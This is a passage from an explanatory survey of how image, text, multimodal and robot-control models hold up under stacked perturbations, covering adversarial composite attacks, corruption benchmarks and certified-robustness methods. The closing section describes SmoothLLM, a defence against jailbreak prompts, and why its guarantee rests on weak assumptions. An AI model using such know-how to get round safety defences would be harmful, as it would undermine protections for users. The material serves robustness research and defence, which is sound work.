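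The search can still miss the worst case because it picks the strength of each change without accounting for the changes that follow. Choosing all the strengths jointly did worse in practice, even though a joint search could pick the same values. On CIFAR-10, a joint search over all six changes fooled a standard network on 91.5% of the images the network had classified correctly, while noise alone fooled it on 100%. The joint search could have matched noise alone by setting the other five changes to zero, so it must have got stuck on weaker settings. Scores for combined changes may therefore overstate robustness by more than single-change scores do, because there are more settings to search.

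### Accuracy as changes are added

The table shows ImageNet accuracy for three ResNet-50 networks. One was trained normally, one on noisy images, and one on stacks of all six changes. Each column keeps the changes from the column to its left and adds more.

| Network | Clean | Hue | + saturation | + rotation and brightness | + contrast | + noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 50.9% | 45.8% | 25.8% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
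| Noise-trained | 62.4% | 38.1% | 33.9% | 14.4% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| Composition-trained | 60.0% | 51.0% | 48.2% | 42.2% | 38.9% | 11.8% |

Noise alone takes the standard network to 0.0%, so its final fall to 0.0% is not evidence about stacking. The other declines are more informative. The network loses between 4 and 8 points when saturation, rotation, brightness or contrast is changed alone, but it loses another 30 when all four are added to a change of hue.

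Training on noise did not help against the five other changes. The noise-trained network scored 9.0% when these were applied in sequence, less than half the standard network's score. Its lower clean accuracy explains only part of this. On CIFAR-10, noise training made a ResNet-50 more sensitive to each of the five changes on its own. For example, changing the brightness made the noise-trained network misclassify 11.7% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 3.3% for the standard network. Wang and colleagues found the opposite for most visible changes, but their network was already robust to noise.

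### What the separate tests would have predicted

The table below gives two predictions of the score under five stacked changes, leaving out noise, based on Hsiung and colleagues' single-change scores. One prediction adds the effects in percentage points, and the other adds them in log-odds. The third image collection, SVHN, contains photographs of house numbers.

| Images | Network | Clean | Predicted, points add | Predicted, odds multiply | Measured |
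|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.1% | 28.2% | 24.6% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet | Noise-trained | 62.4% | 7.4% | 14.8% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet | Composition-trained | 60.0% | 41.4% | 41.2% | 38.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 95.2% | 68.9% | 36.9% | 44.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise-trained | 87.0% | 44.0% | 25.8% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Composition-trained | 82.3% | 70.9% | 68.9% | 66.0% |
| SVHN | Standard | 95.4% | 82.0% | 67.3% | 68.7% |
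| SVHN | Noise-trained | 90.3% | 57.2% | 35.8% | 34.7% |
| SVHN | Composition-trained | 93.4% | 87.3% | 85.2% | 82.8% |

Adding percentage points works fairly well on ImageNet but badly on the other two collections, where the standard and noise-trained networks score 13 to 25 points below the prediction. The log-odds rule is off by at most about 7 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

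The margin model can explain why log-odds work better. If margins follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) and each change lowers the margin by a fixed number of points, then their effects on the log-odds add exactly. Most of the surprising harm on CIFAR-10 and SVHN could therefore come from small losses of margin adding up, without any change making another more damaging.

Even so, the separate tests would have missed many of the images at risk. On CIFAR-10, the five changes applied one at a time fooled the noise-trained network on 19.3%, 2.6%, 9.3%, 11.7% and 8.4% of the images it had classified correctly. Together, the separate tests could therefore have caught at most 51.3% of those images, but all five changes combined fooled the network on 75.5%. So at least 24% of the images failed only when the changes were combined.

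The log-odds rule is also more accurate when noise is added. On ImageNet with all six changes, the noise-trained network scores 2.8%. The log-odds rule predicts 5.0%, while adding points predicts −21.5%, which is impossible. The composition-trained network scores 11.8%, compared with predictions of 13.6% from the log-odds rule and 6.6% from adding points.

This rule cannot generally replace testing combinations. It greatly overestimated the robustness of Rowe and colleagues' union-trained network, which was trained on several changes but never on two at once. Hsiung and colleagues have no network of that kind, so their results may come from cases where prediction is easier.

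### How much the order matters

A tester who applies changes in an arbitrary order can overestimate robustness considerably. With all six changes on CIFAR-10, the noise-trained ResNet-50 scored 10.8% when the program shuffled the order and 3.7% when it searched for a bad one. With the five changes other than noise, it scored 31.5% and 21.3% respectively. The log-odds prediction for those five was 25.8%, so the combined harm was smaller than predicted when the order was shuffled and larger when the program searched for a bad one.

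Hsiung and colleagues repeated the six-change test ten times with different starting points. The searched order gave significantly lower accuracy than the random order for every network, so the gap is not due to chance. But some of it may reflect how the program searches, as their tests of pairs on ImageNet suggest. Rotation followed by noise made the noise-trained network misclassify 60.6% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 52.5% for noise followed by rotation. The difference was about as large when noise was paired with hue or contrast, and smaller with brightness or saturation, but noise caused more errors when applied second in all five pairs.

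Rotating a noisy image gives nearly the same result as adding suitably rotated noise to a rotated image, so a perfect attacker should do almost equally well in either order. The main exception is that rotation weakens the noise a little by blending neighbouring pixels. But when noise comes first, the attack program has to compute it before the angle is available, whereas it can fit noise added last to the finished image. This limitation could account for much of the 8-point difference.

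The pairs also show that combining perturbations does not always do more harm than the separate tests suggest. Rotation alone made the noise-trained network misclassify 19.9% of the images it had originally classified correctly, and noise alone 46.3%. Those rates add up to 66.2%, compared with 60.6% for rotation followed by noise. Across the five pairs, the combined rate never exceeded the sum of the separate rates by more than about one point.

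### Rankings under noise and under composition

Single-change tests would still be useful for choosing between models if they ranked them in the same order as composite tests. Hsiung and colleagues checked this with the top ten CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models with AutoAttack, a set of four noise attacks. They compared that ranking with the one from their composite tests using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated.

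The coefficients were low, but the 2023 version of the paper labels them confusingly. *CARBEN*, by the same group, gives 0.16 as the correlation between AutoAttack and the five-change test without noise, and 0.38 as the correlation between AutoAttack and the test with all six changes. This is more plausible than the 2023 version's description of 0.16 as the correlation between random and searched order, which would mean that two versions of the same attack produce almost unrelated model rankings.

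Neither figure is strong evidence on its own. With only ten models, a measured correlation of 0.38 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. The models also all come from the top of one leaderboard, so their noise scores are probably close together, and small differences can change their ranking. Scores near zero on the composite test are also hard to rank reliably. Three noise-trained networks in the main experiments scored 1.5%, 1.5% and 1.7% with all six changes.

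CARBEN's own leaderboard gives clearer examples. These were its top three CIFAR-10 entries in 2022.

| Network | AutoAttack | Five changes | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition-trained | 41.92% | 70.33% | 21.70% |
| Noise-trained with generated images | 56.85% | 22.21% | 6.56% |
| Larger network, 100 million synthetic images | 66.10% | 17.37% | 4.88% |

The ranking under AutoAttack is the exact reverse of the ranking under either stack. Hsiung and colleagues trained the network in the first row on the same six changes that the leaderboard uses, so its result is not very surprising. The other two rows are more informative because neither network had this advantage. The larger one does 9 points better under noise but worse under both stacks. On ImageNet, the two entries below the composition-trained network also swap places between AutoAttack and the six-change test.

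The leaderboard does not seem to have attracted much later work. In May 2026, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues were still inviting submissions on the project's code page, *Composite-Adv*, but the page lists only networks from the original paper. Testing one change at a time also remains normal practice. *TESTNAV* (2026), which introduces a method of searching for harmful combinations, notes that widely used benchmarks for images, text and code test each family of changes separately.

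### Training on stacked changes

Hsiung and colleagues made their composition-trained networks by further training a noise-trained network on images with all six changes, at strengths chosen to fool it. Training from scratch was unstable. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under five changes rose from 21.3% for the noise-trained ResNet-50 to 66.0% for the composition-trained network, and accuracy under six rose from 3.7% to 18.8%.

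Compared with noise training, composition training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.0% to 82.3% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.2% to 38.7%. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 62.4% to 60.0% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.9% to 20.9%. Someone who only needs resistance to noise would therefore be better off with the noise-trained network. On SVHN, composition training raised clean accuracy by 3 points over noise training but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 7 points.

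Training on CIFAR-10 with the order of changes chosen by search instead of at random raised the score under six changes from 18.8% to 21.8%, but took 28 hours instead of 16 on eight GPUs. Hsiung and colleagues used only random order for ImageNet, where even that took about three days on 64 GPUs.

Training on combined changes at random strengths gave about two thirds of the improvement that training on the worst strengths gave. Hsiung and colleagues took a larger network already trained on noise and continued training it on CIFAR-10 images with colour and geometry changes at random strengths and in random orders. Its accuracy under five changes rose from 8.1% to 47.5%, compared with 67.8% for a network trained on the worst strengths found by a search.

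Real photographs with several changes at once can be difficult to collect. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead learns a separate model of each natural change and applies the models in sequence to produce training images. Training on these images improved robustness to combined high brightness and high contrast by nearly 25% over the baseline methods.

The ImageNet network still gets 88% of images wrong when all six changes are combined, so Hsiung and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their training makes networks robust to any combination of the six. They also trained and tested on the same changes with the same budgets, so the results don't show whether the benefit extends to changes left out of training.

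### Whether people would still recognise the images

The test is fair only if the images still match their labels after the combined changes. CARBEN, by the same group, describes the images as "semantically similar and/or natural-looking". Both papers print examples, but neither reports a test with people.

Hue is the most doubtful of these changes. CARBEN suggests that a filter on the camera lens could change hue and saturation, but an ordinary filter would not turn every colour into its opposite. This hardly matters for many objects, which can be recognised by their shape. When the hue changed, the standard network lost only 2 points on house numbers but 25 on ImageNet, where some classes, such as lemons and oranges, differ partly in colour. A person might also mistake a lemon for an orange if its hue had changed enough, so it would be unfair to count the same mistake as a failure of the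 network.

Brightness and contrast changes can together destroy detail that either alone would preserve. Raising brightness by 0.2 turns the top 20% of the range into the maximum value, and multiplying contrast by 1.3 does the same to the top 23%. Raising brightness and then contrast does this to the top 43%, so clouds in a bright sky could vanish completely. If contrast is raised first, the figure is 38%.

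The composition-trained networks provide some indirect evidence that most images remain recognisable. On CIFAR-10, the composition-trained ResNet-50 classified 66.0% of all images correctly under the worst five-change stack the program found, while the noise-trained one classified 21.3% correctly under the same budgets. At least 44.7% of the images were therefore misclassified by the noise-trained network but not by the composition-trained one. If the search was reasonably thorough, the stacks left enough information in those images to identify the object. However, networks can use cues that people miss, so this doesn't replace asking people to label a sample of the stacked images. That would be most useful for ImageNet with all six changes, where even the composition-trained network gets most images wrong and its score can't show how many of them are still recognisable.

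## Image networks trained on one corruption at a time

In the experiments so far, an attack program searched for the perturbation strengths, and sometimes the order, that did the most damage. Since most bad photographs aren't the work of an attacker, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) asked in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* whether a network that has learned to handle several corruptions separately can handle them together when there is no attacker. A corruption here is a perturbation of fixed strength that a program applies to every image.

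Mason and colleagues used six corruptions: a contrast change, blur, impulse noise (which overwrites random pixels), colour inversion (as in a photographic negative), a 90-degree rotation and a swirl. Together with clean images, these made seven training conditions, and no training image had more than one corruption. The test images had between two and six. There are 1,950 possible combinations if different orders are counted separately, and the team tested 160 of them: all 30 pairs, 40 combinations of three, and 30 each of four, five and six.

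They repeated the experiment on 47 kinds of handwritten character, where random guessing would be right about 2% of the time, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 (10%) and on photographs of 388 people's faces (about 0.3%).

### Three ways of training

The first method is ordinary training, in which a single network learns to label images from all seven conditions.

The second method, contrastive training, adds a penalty that depends on the network's representation of each image, which is the list of numbers in its second-to-last layer. The penalty is low when two versions of the same photograph, such as one blurred and one rotated, have similar representations and different photographs have dissimilar ones. A network is called *invariant* to a corruption if the corruption doesn't change its representation of an image. The hope is that a network invariant to blur and to rotation separately will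 also be invariant to the two combined.

The third method, a modular network, starts with a network that Mason and colleagues trained on clean images and then froze. For each corruption, they trained a small module between two layers to turn the network's representation of a corrupted image into that of the clean one. They chose each module's position by briefly training one at every possible position and seeing which did best on images with that corruption alone. If a test image is both blurred and inverted, the program switches on both modules.

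### Accuracy on pairs and longer stacks

On single corruptions, all three methods were nearly as accurate as a network trained and tested on clean images. With ordinary and contrastive training, accuracy was still far above chance on pairs and fairly good on stacks of three, but rarely above chance on five or six. Learning the corruptions separately therefore partly carries over to combinations. Contrastive training was only slightly better than ordinary training. The modular network had the highest average accuracy for every dataset and stack size except pairs of corruptions on faces.

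The failures on long stacks are hard to interpret because the images may no longer be recognisable. Blur averages neighbouring pixels and noise overwrites some of them, and every stack of five or six includes at least one of the two. Mason and colleagues do not report testing whether people could recognise the images. They also tried a fourth method, a chain of networks, each meant to undo one kind of corruption. It did fairly badly on stacks of two or three but often beat all the other methods on longer ones. So images corrupted by at least some of the long stacks still contained usable information that the other networks had not used.

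Pairs of reversible corruptions lose no information. Inverting an image replaces each pixel value with its distance from the maximum, and a 90-degree rotation only moves pixels around. A program can undo both exactly, in either order, and then give the clean image to an ordinary classifier, which would score at the ceiling. But neither ordinary nor contrastive training reached the ceiling on any pair, and lost information can't explain the shortfall on the reversible ones.

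A more likely reason is that training images with one corruption each don't determine how a network will handle combinations. A network can learn to recognise dogs in negative images and in rotated images without learning inversion and rotation as separate operations that it could apply one after the other. Its behaviour on an image that is both inverted and rotated then depends on how it happens to generalise.

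The ceiling may be slightly too high for handwriting. An N on its side looks like a Z, so a network could lose a few points even if it handled the combination perfectly. This problem doesn't affect faces or the objects in CIFAR-10.

### Whether invariance predicts accuracy on stacks

If a network's invariance to single corruptions predicted its accuracy on combined corruptions, testers could examine its neurons instead of building the combinations. Mason and colleagues tested for this relationship with two scores for each neuron in the second-to-last layer. Both scores use the neuron's average responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the class that activates it most.

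The first score is 1 minus the gap between the neuron's largest and smallest responses across clean images and the relevant single corruptions. The second is 1 minus the gap between its response to the combined corruptions and the closest of those other responses. In the worked example, a neuron responds at 1.000 to clean images, 0.998 after a contrast change and 0.955 after blur. Each corruption alone barely changes its response, so its first score is 0.955. With both applied, its response falls to 0.638, which gives a second score of 0.683.

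On handwritten characters, the first score did not correlate meaningfully with accuracy on the stacks. Despite its lower invariance, the modular network was more accurate on some stacks than the other two methods were on any stack. The second score correlated strongly with accuracy, but calculating it requires stacked images, and a tester who has those can measure accuracy directly.

CIFAR-10 was a partial exception. With ordinary training, accuracy was higher on stacks whose separate corruptions produced more similar responses. Contrastive training made the representations slightly more invariant, and this correlation disappeared. But contrastive training improved accuracy most on CIFAR-10, so invariance may help a little there.

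These results show that similar responses to A(x) and B(x) are weak evidence about B(A(x)), even for someone who can inspect the neurons. They don't rule out that much stronger invariance would help. Contrastive training raised the first score only slightly, although the network saw matched versions of every image, which is about the best case for learning invariance. Mason and colleagues suggest this may be because they chose the penalty's weight based on accuracy on single corruptions, which a heavy penalty reduces.

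### What the modular network has to be told

Unlike the other two, the modular network receives information about which corruptions each test image has. Part of its lead could come from this information, which doesn't come with photographs from ordinary use. The network also needs clean and corrupted versions of the same images for training, as contrastive training does.

The modular network's results also varied much more with the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Mason and colleagues ran three seeds and chose the most instructive one for their main results. With a different seed, the modular network did much worse on faces but better on CIFAR-10 images with five corruptions. Its lead is therefore less secure than the main results suggest.

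Most of this variation came from the modules' positions, which strongly affected accuracy on stacks but may have had little effect on single corruptions. The selection step compared positions only by single-corruption accuracy, so it was unlikely to find the ones that worked best on stacks. Rowe and colleagues' networks had the same problem. They scored similarly on the separate corruptions but differed by 21 points on the composition.

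### Benchmarks that still apply one corruption

Mason and colleagues object that most robustness research tests single corruptions like those in ImageNet-C, although rain, fog and bright sun can occur together. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose 15 corruption types for that benchmark: three kinds of noise, four of blur, snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Testing each type separately shows which one a classifier handles worst.

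Researchers still use ImageNet-C this way. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) tests on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with 15 versions of each of 50,000 photographs, or 750,000 images in total.

Newer benchmarks for vision-language models, which answer questions about images, also test one change at a time. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 such models this way on 49 image changes. They found that how bad an image looks does not reliably predict how much the models' scores fall. On one set of questions, severe darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while mild glass blur, which shifts pixels the way textured glass would, lowered them by 8.1. Testers who combined only the changes that look worst could therefore miss the damaging pairs.

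### Pairs of changes on a large robot-control model

Mason and colleagues' networks are small by current standards. *LIBERO-Plus* ran a similar test on OpenVLA-OFT, which is built on a vision-language model with seven billion parameters and controls a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. The test applied six kinds of change, one at a time and in all 15 pairs, with 2,000 trials per condition.

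Four of the changes mainly affect what the cameras see: new background textures, different lighting, a moved camera, and blur or fog. The table shows how often the robot completed its task under pairs of these changes, next to three predictions based on the single-change results. The predictions assume a success rate of 97.1% with no change, the model's score in the benchmark's main test.

| Pair of changes | First alone | Second alone | Predicted, points add | Predicted, success rates multiply | Predicted, odds multiply | Measured |
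|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background, lighting | 86% | 82% | 71% | 73% | 45% | 67% |
| Background, camera | 86% | 57% | 46% | 51% | 19% | 38% |
| Background, blur or fog | 86% | 72% | 60% | 63% | 31% | 51% |
| Lighting, camera | 82% | 57% | 42% | 48% | 16% | 40% |
| Lighting, blur or fog | 82% | 72% | 57% | 60% | 26% | 54% |
| Camera, blur or fog | 57% | 72% | 32% | 42% | 9% | 37% |

New background textures alone lower performance by only about 11 points, and blur or fog alone lowers it by 26. Combining new textures with blur or fog lowers it by 46 points, 9 more than the sum of the separate drops.

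In *LIBERO-Plus*, whether pairs of changes do worse than predicted depends on how their separate effects are combined. The paper counts two changes as independent if their success rates multiply, meaning that each change leaves the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present. All 15 pairs did worse than this predicts, 12 of them by a statistically significant margin. If independence instead means that each change subtracts the same number of percentage points, seven pairs did worse than predicted and eight did better. If it means that each change multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, all 15 did better. The paper's conclusion that robustness to combined changes cannot be broken down into robustness to each one is therefore too strong.

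The log-odds rule came within about 7 points of Hsiung and colleagues' results on stacked image changes, but here its predictions for the pairs in the table are 18 to 28 points too pessimistic. This may be because the strength of each change varies between trials. If a badly placed camera already makes the robot fail a trial, adding fog can't make the result worse. A tester with only the single-change results would not have known which rule to use.

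The model in this test had not been trained on any of the changes. *LIBERO-Plus* also trained a related version on more than 20,000 demonstrations, collected separately for each kind of change, which raised its success rate with a moved camera from 55.6% to 92.8%. This closely resembles Mason and colleagues' experiment on a much larger scale, but the paper reports results for pairs of changes only for the original model. It would be useful to know how much of the improvement remains when the camera is moved and the picture is also foggy.

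For weaker models, adding a second perturbation can do little further harm. OpenVLA, from which OpenVLA-OFT was developed, completed 76.5% of the unchanged tasks but only 4.4% with different lighting and 1.1% with a moved camera. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) estimates how much OpenVLA's risk of failure falls when one or both of these changes are removed from tasks that have both. Removing only the lighting change lowers the risk by 0.04, removing only the camera change lowers it by 0.19, and removing both lowers it by 0.86. The camera change alone therefore adds 0.82 to the risk and the lighting change alone adds 0.67, so the combined increase of 0.86 is far below their sum. For π0.5, another robot model, which is sensitive mainly to blur, the effects mostly add.

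### Damaged text, images and sound

In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined corruptions of a question's text, image and sound. They dropped or shuffled words, added noise to the image or covered parts of it, and silenced or removed parts of the sound. Four large models answered questions under 29 such combinations. On average, the combined harm was smaller than the sum of the separate harms for every model and every type of combination, although 5 of these 16 results were not statistically significant. With damaged text and images, Gemini 3 Flash scored 71.4%, compared with the 59.9% expected from adding the separate harms. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 66.8%, close to the expected 65.9%.

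I̶t is hard to take the Gemini result at face value.

It scored 67.4% with the heaviest word-dropping alone, 67.8% with the heaviest image noise alone, and 71.4% with both. Adding image noise to word-dropping should not make a question easier. Kang and colleagues excluded corrupted images and sounds that raters could no longer interpret, which can leave an easier set of questions, but the raters kept nearly 98% of the noisy images. The single and combined scores are probably not comparable for some other reason, so they are weak evidence that the harms overlap. The combinations also never applied two corruptions to the same image.

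Their checks with people are more useful, because they measure how much information the corruptions destroy. Raters judged that the original answer was still defensible for 99.3% of clean questions, 94.7% with the worst text corruption and 92.4% with the worst image corruption. This fell to 88.5% with the most damaging combination of text and image corruption, and to 84.8% when sound was corrupted too. A tester who checked only single corruptions would therefore overestimate how many questions still had a valid answer under combined corruptions. Invalid questions explain only part of the harm, though, because even on questions whose answer was still defensible, the combination of text and image corruption lowered the models' scores by 12.0 points and people's by 3.2.

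## Mathematical guarantees for combined changes to images and text

In its most common form, a certificate proves that a model gives the same output for every input within a distance R of an input x. Any input that changes the model's output must then be at least R away from x, a minimum that a single-axis test doesn't provide. A certificate also doesn't depend on how well a program searched for failures, unlike the robust accuracies in the experiments so far.

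### When two budgets add up

Suppose perturbation A moves x by at most a, and perturbation B moves any input by at most b, measured in the same way. Then B(A(x)) lies within a + b of x, because the total distance moved can't exceed the sum of the two steps. If a + b is no larger than the certified radius R, the certificate covers the combination without further testing.

If an image classifier has a certified radius of R = 0.5 in ℓ2 distance (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), and perturbations A and B can each move an image by up to 0.4, the certificate covers either perturbation alone. Together they can move the image by up to 0.8, which is outside the certified region. They move it less if they change different pixels (up to 0.57, still outside the region) and not at all if they cancel out. The classifier may still be right outside the region, but the certificate doesn't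 guarantee that for the pair.

The rule holds only if B moves every input, including A(x), by at most b, and all distances use the same measure. For example, an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so ℓ∞ noise of 4/255 can move it by as much as 6.1 in ℓ2 distance.

### Changes that have no small size

Moving a white pen stroke on a black background by one pixel turns some black pixels white. The digit looks the same, but the ℓ∞ distance between the two images is 1, the largest possible. No useful classifier could be certified to that radius. Every image lies within 0.5 of a plain grey one, so a classifier certified to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 around both a 7 and a 1 would have to give the grey image both labels. This is why Rowe and colleagues treat rotation and shift as a separate threat instead of giving them an ℓ∞ budget.

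Text has the same problem. A common measure is Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) uses it to limit the size of a change, which suits typing errors. But replacing one letter turns "the drug is not safe" into "the drug is now safe", while translating the sentence into Korean replaces almost every character. A limit high enough to allow the translation would also let an attacker substitute any other sentence of similar length.

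### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a classifier with a robustness certificate. The classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, labels each copy and returns the most common label. Two similar images produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, so the share of copies given each label can only change gradually as the image changes.

If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies get the winning label, the certified ℓ2 radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, the radius is 0.5, as in the example above. If the image moves by δ, the winning share is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ). A move of 0.4 leaves a share of at least 58%, but a move of 0.8 could leave only 27%.

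The certificate applies to the voting classifier, not to the original network. The program has to estimate p from a sample of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

### Blur, brightness and rotation together

Smoothing can work for changes that are large in pixel distance if the program randomises the amount of the change itself. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certifies robustness to blur by adding a random amount of blur to each copy of the image. Blurring an image twice is the same as blurring it once by a larger amount, so an attacker's blur only shifts the random amounts. The budget is therefore measured in blur rather than pixel distance.

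For combined changes, the program draws a random setting for each change in every copy. With brightness b and contrast k, a pixel value x becomes eᵏ(x + b), and the certificate covers a region of pairs (k, b). Roughly, if the size of each change is expressed as a fraction of the maximum certified for that change alone, the combination is covered when the squares of these fractions add up to less than 1. Two changes can therefore both be at 70% of their maximums, but not at 80%. The exact condition includes a correction because contrast also rescales brightness.

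To certify blur and brightness together, the vote has to come from copies of the image in which both vary. Separate certificates for blur and brightness from two voting classifiers would not certify the combination, because each applies only to its own classifier.

Rotation is harder to certify because each rotation blends neighbouring pixels, so two rotations of 15 degrees don't give exactly the same image as one of 30 degrees. Li and colleagues check a dense series of angles and use pixel noise to certify a radius R around the rotated image at each one. They also calculate an upper limit M on the ℓ2 distance between the image at any angle and the nearest image they checked. If M is smaller than R, the certificate covers all the angles in between. A rotation of 30 degrees changes the image by a large pixel distance, but the steps between neighbouring angles are small enough for the ordinary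 pixel-noise certificate.

To include a brightness change and ℓ2 noise of size r, R has to exceed √((M + r)² + B²), where B is the brightness change converted to the same units. For example, if M = 0.10, r = 0.05 and B = 0.20, R has to exceed 0.25. The noise adds directly to M because both are pixel changes and could point in the same direction.

The table shows certified accuracy, the share of images that the classifier provably labels correctly under every change within the budget. Brightness changes by up to 20% when combined with rotation and by up to 30% when combined with scaling (enlarging or shrinking the image).

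| Images and first change | First change alone | + brightness | + ℓ2 noise of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, rotation up to 30° | 30.4% | 26.8% | 26.6% |
| ImageNet, scaling up to 30% | 26.4% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 30° | 63.6% | 61.4% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 30% | 58.8% | 54.2% | 51.2% |

Adding brightness changes to rotation lowers certified accuracy by only 3.6 points on ImageNet. The smoothing needed to get a certificate at all lowers accuracy much more. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of the clean images correctly, compared with 46.2% for the smoothed network for rotation. The noise in the last column is also very weak, at less than a hundredth of the size that ℓ∞ noise of 4/255 can reach on ImageNet. These results therefore don't show that anyone has solved the combination of noise and rotation on which Rowe and colleagues' networks failed.

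The smoothed networks also performed well when Li and colleagues attacked them. Under rotation alone on ImageNet, the ordinary network scored 37.0% and the smoothed one 37.8%. When brightness changes and noise were added, the ordinary network fell to 14.0%, while the network smoothed for that combination scored 36.4%. The proof certified only 26.6% of images, so about 10% withstood the attacks but could not be certified.

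Li and colleagues also certified changes in brightness, contrast, shift and blur applied together in a fixed order. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 32.8%, but the maximum shift and blur were much smaller than in their tests of each alone. These certificates allow pixel values above the maximum or below zero. Real image files cut values off at those limits, which can destroy detail that the proof assumes is still there, as the example of clouds in a bright sky showed.

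Longer combinations quickly become impractical to check if they include several changes like rotation. Li and colleagues used 556 angles in one CIFAR-10 setup. Checking 556 sizes at each angle would require about 309,000 images, each with up to 10,000 noisy copies. They also argue that images with more than two changes can be hard even for people to recognise, so they mostly tested one or two.

### Lists of permitted edits

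For text, the user can replace the distance budget with a list of permitted edits. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) introduces a small language for writing such lists. Each rule has a pattern to match, a set of replacements and a maximum number of uses. For example, allowing up to two deletions of stop words (common words such as "the" and "is") and up to two synonym substitutions takes two rules, each with a limit of two. The resulting set contains every sentence these edits can produce, including those made with fewer edits than the limits allow.

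A sentence can contain several edits, but they can't overlap, so no word can be edited twice. If the rules permit one synonym and one swap of neighbouring vowels, "This house is nice" can become "This huose is pleasant" but not "This house is plaesant". A user who wants to cover misspelled synonyms has to declare them as a separate edit.

The 2020 method, A3T, trains networks to resist all combinations on the list. Words enter the network as lists of numbers, so the program can draw a region around the results of all possible single edits and stretch it by the total number of edits allowed. The stretched region contains every combination, for the same reason that two changes of sizes a and b move an input by at most a + b. It also contains many points that match no real sentence, and training a network to resist all of them can reduce its accuracy. On one task where the network reads film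 reviews letter by letter, this approach alone cut accuracy on unaltered reviews from 77.0% to 58.8%. A3T therefore uses regions only for substitutions and searches directly for the most damaging deletions, swaps and duplications, which kept accuracy at 70.2% on the same task.

The next table shows results for networks that process the reviews word by word. A review counts as correctly classified only if the network labels every permitted variant correctly.

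| Permitted edits, up to two of each | Ordinary training | A3T |
|---|---|---|
| Delete stop words, substitute synonyms | 64.4% | 71.2% |
| Duplicate words, substitute synonyms | 47.9% | 62.7% |
| All three | 42.4% | 59.8% |

Ordinary training gave 82.4% accuracy on unedited reviews, and A3T gave about 78% to 80%. Zhang and colleagues got the figures in the table by running the network on every variant, which is as conclusive as a proof when the list of variants is finite. This is feasible for word edits because a 56-word text with up to four deletions and two synonyms has at most 68,002 variants. But a 300-character text with up to four deleted letters and one substituted letter has about 20 billion.

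Checking every variant also showed that an attack can miss many failures. One network trained on examples from HotFlip, a gradient-based attack on text, scored 70.4% against HotFlip when the attacker could insert one letter and substitute another, but it labelled every variant correctly for only 33.4% of reviews.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, found a way to cover all the combinations without running each one. An LSTM is a network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary as a list of numbers. Suppose the phrase is "to the movie", and the rules permit deleting "to" or "the" once and replacing "movie" with "film" or "movies". That gives nine phrases. Their method, ARC, goes through them as follows:

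1. It groups the summaries by the edits used so far. After "to the", one group holds the summary with no deletion, and another holds the summaries of "to" and "the" alone.
2. It replaces each group with a range for every number in the summary. If a number lies between 1 and 2 for some phrases and between 10 and 12 for others, the range runs from 1 to 12.
3. It feeds these ranges through the network with the next word. It handles the original word "movie" separately and uses one range for the replacements "film" and "movies".
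4. At the end, it has ranges for no edits, a deletion, a replacement and both. If every point in them gives the right label, the proof covers all nine phrases.

ARC therefore checks phrases with both edits directly, without assuming anything about how the separate effects combine. For fixed limits on the edits, its computation grows in proportion to sentence length. But its ranges include values that no phrase produces, such as 5 in the example, so ARC can fail to certify a safe sentence. Zhang and colleagues report that networks trained with ARC were more robust to combined edits than those trained with earlier methods. ARC works on LSTMs and their variants, not on the transformers behind current language models.

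### Language models in 2025 and 2026

SmoothLLM is a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce content it should refuse. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and follows the majority of the responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gives the formula for its certificate. For example, if each copy has an 80% chance of not producing a jailbreak, a vote among ten copies prevents one with a probability of 99.4%.

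That chance comes from an assumption that the attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this rarely holds in practice, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. The paper instead assumes that the attack fails with at least a certain probability, based on measurements of existing attacks. This assumption is more realistic, but a new attack could behave differently, so the result is weaker than a proof that covers every prompt within a budget.

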